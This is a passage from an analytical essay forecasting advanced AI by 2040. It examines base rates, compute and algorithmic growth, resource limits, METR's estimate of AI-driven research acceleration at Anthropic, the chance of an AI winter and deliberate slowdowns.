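Davidson thinks this method gives too high a figure. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, which makes even Herbert Simon look cautious. He therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance. If the chance in the first year was 1 in X, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, becomes:

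m / (n + m + X − 1)

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

To choose a starting chance, Davidson considered other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. He favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year. Within that range, the decades of failure make little difference. Seventy years without success lower a yearly chance of 1 in 300, for example, to 1 in 370. So anyone who uses this method to give AGI a tiny chance by 2040 is relying mostly on a belief about how hard the problem looked in 1956, rather than on what has happened since.

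The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's middle estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted the work of researchers, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. The figures differ because research and computing have grown so fast. The computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about 64 times between Rosenblatt's perceptron and GPT-4, and has probably doubled seven or eight times since. At the recent pace, it would double another 30 times by 2040. Only if that pace continues, and each doubling counts as one attempt, does Laplace's original rule give about 29% rather than 16%.

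Davidson combined the methods, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Advanced AI doesn't have to do that much, so it should be more likely than AGI by 2036.

Davidson did not intend these as final forecasts. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. That person would not know whether the AI of 2026 could write working software or couldn't form a sentence. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, the method also treats each year as having the same unknown chance of success, although most technologies come from accumulated work. Davidson argues that this simplification barely changes the result.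 Leaving out seventy years of partial success changes it much more, so the 4% and the 16% are at best starting points, to revise once we look at what AI can do and why it has improved.

### What has driven progress

A rough way to divide up the causes is to write effective compute, which includes better algorithms, as a product:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

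Suppose that each year spending on the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold and chips do 1.4 times as many operations per dollar as the year before. Training compute then grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

It is easier to compare the causes with logarithms, because these turn multiplication into addition. They also suit the subject, since each tenfold increase in compute has tended to bring a similar improvement. In logarithms to base 10, the yearly growth is:

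0.56 (spending) + 0.15 (chips) + 0.48 (algorithms) ≈ 1.18

On these figures, growth in spending supplies nearly half of the progress. If spending stopped growing, the total would fall to 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, or about 4.2-fold annual growth.

The inputs are reasonable but uncertain. Fivefold growth in training compute is at the top of Epoch AI's range, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by 30% to 40% a year. In 2024 its researchers estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, but their range of 5 to 14 months gives anywhere from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Across that range, if compute is growing fivefold, progress would continue at between 42% and 61% of its current pace if spending stopped growing. The efficiency estimate also covers only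 pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

The three causes are linked, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and some improvements only show up in large models. The table shows what would happen if algorithmic progress slowed along with growth in compute, and what it would take to make up the loss.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Combined growth | Pace compared with now |
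|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 100% |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 53% |
| 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 38% |
| 1.4-fold | 10-fold | 14-fold | 97% |

A slowdown's effect on a forecast depends on how far away advanced AI already is. Suppose spending stops growing at the end of 2030 and progress falls to 53% of its earlier pace. A capability that was five years away at the end of 2026 would arrive in late 2032 instead of at the end of 2031. One that was ten years away would arrive in 2042 instead of 2036. A slowdown in the 2030s would therefore hardly change a forecast of advanced AI by 2030, but it could move a forecast for the mid-2030s past 2040.

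### Money, power, chips and data

Spending on the largest training runs can't keep growing 3.6-fold a year until 2040. If the largest run cost $1 billion today, at that rate the largest run nine years from now would cost about $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly output. Even if spending only doubled each year, the largest run would cost $16 trillion by 2040. So compute growth will almost certainly slow before 2040, though companies could still afford several more years of fast growth.

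Electricity would run short at about the same time. If compute grows fivefold each year but chips become 1.4 times as efficient, the power needed grows 3.6-fold each year. In under eight years, a training run that uses 200 megawatts now would need as much power as the whole world generates. Well before that, developers would have to wait for power stations and grid connections, which often take years to build. They can avoid some of this delay by spreading a run across several sites.

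Chip supply could become a problem sooner, because new chip factories are slow to build. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing power may be rising. This is a mixed sign for AI progress, because it could happen if better algorithms made each chip more useful faster than manufacturers could increase supply. Higher prices would mean fewer operations per dollar, which could temporarily shrink or eliminate the 1.4-fold gain from chips.

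Data is the hardest limit to judge. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers projected that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Since then, more progress has come from reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers more than text. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics and programming but far rarer in management or negotiation. A data shortage might therefore slow progress on the kinds of computer work that AI does worst now.

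There is little sign of any of these limits yet. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis from the public version. METR's assessment covers only one of the fourteen years in a forecast for 2040.

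### Ideas that get harder to find

Better algorithms require research rather than new power stations, and research tends to become less productive as a field matures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth of several technologies by the number of people working on them. The density of computer chips had doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

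So a smooth curve may hide rapidly growing effort. If the same is true of AI algorithms, improving them threefold a year until 2040 would take more and more researchers. One possibility is that research gets harder at a steady rate over time. In chips, the effort needed rose about 7% a year. At that rate, AI would need about 2.6 times as many researchers after fourteen years, and AI companies could probably hire that many.

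Research may instead get harder with each improvement, however quickly the improvements come. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. If efficiency tripled every year, it would double 22 times by 2040, so AI would make the same amount of progress in a third of the time and need roughly 20 times as many researchers. Finding and training that many people in fourteen years would be very hard. Whether algorithms keep improving may then depend on how much of the research AI can do.

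### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and holding around fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

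METR's main estimate was that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team wasn't unanimous. He adds that the confidence interval around METR's benchmark result of 1.9 times covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

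When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its later improvement look too large, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Either way, 1.4 is probably a better guide than 1.9 for forecasting progress across the whole industry.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If so, other improvements must have sped up enormously. Suppose Anthropic's index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and the old pace was 15-fold growth a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would mean about 170-fold growth a year. If compute still grew fivefold, everything else, including better algorithms and training problems, would have to improve 34-fold a year instead of threefold. If the pace were only 1.3 times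 as fast, which is METR's low figure, everything else would have to improve about sevenfold a year, which is much easier to believe. METR said a large acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends so heavily on compute.

How much of the speed-up comes from AI is even less certain. METR guesses about 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the figure. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their result need not contradict METR's, because money also buys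 staff, experiments and data.

Surveys of individual workers don't settle the matter. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may use the extra speed on less important tasks. A company's progress can speed up even less, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may then wait a week for chips.

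Anthropic's published estimates were a little lower than METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR recalculated one of the company's indicators and got 1.97. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times for a newer model, as Mowshowitz notes.

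These figures are closer than they look, because Anthropic was estimating AI's contribution alone, while METR's "twice as fast" covers every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's factor of two. The companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), likewise says only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The dispute is more about whether readers should have known how close the threshold was than about the size of the effect.

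Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed his full statement, in which he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. His reasons are plausible, but they also suit a company about to sell shares. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts slightly in favour of their estimate.

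### When the loop would sustain itself

A speed-up from AI is not the same as a self-sustaining loop, in which AI's improvements to itself would keep progress going, or make it faster and faster, without growing help from people. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to k times as much further improvement, because the better AI helps with more research. The further improvement leads to more in turn, and the total is:

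total = x × (1 + k + k² + …) = x / (1 − k)

Here x is the progress that would have happened without AI's help, and k is less than 1. The loop doubles the pace of progress if k is 0.5 and makes it ten times as fast if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, each round adds at least as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit until something else runs short.

If AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, k is about 0.4. A loop of that strength is useful but far from self-sustaining, so the improvements would soon die away if human researchers and new chips stopped contributing. This fits METR's conclusion, as McCandlish summarizes it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The staff METR interviewed also described AI mainly as an assistant.

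But k can change. It would rise if AI took over more of the research, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. It would fall if ideas got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them, or if researchers ran out of chips for their experiments. The early 2027 dates from Lifland and colleagues depend on k rising quickly, and one year of data from one company can't show whether it will.

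How long the speed-up lasts matters more for 2040 than whether it is 1.4 times or 1.9 times this year. If AI doubled the pace of progress for only one more year, developers would gain a year, whereas doubling it until 2040 would fit 28 years of progress into 14 and more than make up for a halt in the growth of spending. The evidence so far makes it more likely that algorithmic progress keeps up as compute growth slows, but it is weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

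### The chance of another winter

AI's earlier slumps offer a crude base rate. If we accept the usual count of two winters in the 70 years since 1956, and slumps come at random, the chance of at least one more by 2040 is:

1 − exp(−14 × 2/70) ≈ 33%

If only the slump of the late 1980s counts, the chance is 18%. Like the rule of succession, this calculation uses almost no information about the present.

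The biggest difference from earlier decades is who pays for AI. AI research in the 1970s depended on a few government sponsors, and expert-system companies in the 1980s depended on customers who mostly couldn't maintain the systems they bought. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion a year from individuals and firms.

The leading AI companies' revenue has also been growing faster. Todd calculates that it rose 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. Much of the latest rise came from Anthropic, and he expects its growth to slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Revenue can't keep growing eightfold a year for long, for the same reason that spending can't.

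An AI winter today would probably start with investors rather than governments. Companies are building data centres for the customers they expect in a few years, and even healthy growth may disappoint investors who paid for faster growth. Anthropic's sale of shares, planned for November 2026, could be the largest ever, according to KSL. The sale would give the company more money to spend but also expose it to swings in the stock market. A crash before 2040 seems at least as likely as the base rate suggests.

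A crash would slow progress less than the term "AI winter" suggests. If developers halved their training budgets and then held them there, the cut itself would set progress back by about three months at the recent pace, because effective compute has been growing so fast. The end of spending growth would matter far more, but progress would still continue at roughly half speed if companies kept enough researchers. Much of the important technical work continued through earlier slumps. The winters in the usual histories lasted about six years each, so a winter of that length that began in 2028 would end around 2034.

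Adoption might hold up even better. Firms that find AI useful would have little reason to stop using it just because its developer's share price had fallen, and unused data centres could make it cheaper. The share of American workers who used the internet did not fall after the dot-com crash. A crash could still delay general use, since firms tend to put off large reorganisations when money is short.

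A return to the scarce funding and interest of the 1970s therefore looks unlikely before 2040. It would probably take both a crash and a long failure to make AI reliable, driving away customers as well as investors.

### Deliberate slowing

Progress could also slow because people choose to slow it. They would most likely do this when AI was working well enough to worry them, whereas past AI winters followed disappointing results. Those slumps are therefore no guide to how likely a deliberate slowdown is. The possibility of one also makes extrapolation less safe, because the case for holding capabilities back gets stronger as they improve faster.

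On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next flagship model by two months makes no real difference to a forecast for 2040. The delay may not even set progress back by two months, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and then use all the improvements in the next training run. OpenAI's rapid progress in pretraining in 2026, after two slow years, may have been an example of this.

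Longer restrictions would slow progress more, but the effect would also depend on the kind of restriction. Capping training compute at its present level would remove the 0.70 that compute contributes to yearly growth and leave the 0.48 from algorithms. Progress would slow to about 40% of its recent pace, or less if algorithms need bigger experiments to keep improving. A ban on training more capable models would stop the remaining progress too, for as long as governments could enforce it. Such a ban could still allow the sale of existing models, so firms could keep learning to use them.

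A voluntary slowdown is hard to keep up, because a company that slows down loses customers to rivals that don't. The American government has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. A serious accident could change that quickly, but a limit on American companies alone would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of a long, enforced pause, and most forecasts with early dates assume there won't be one.
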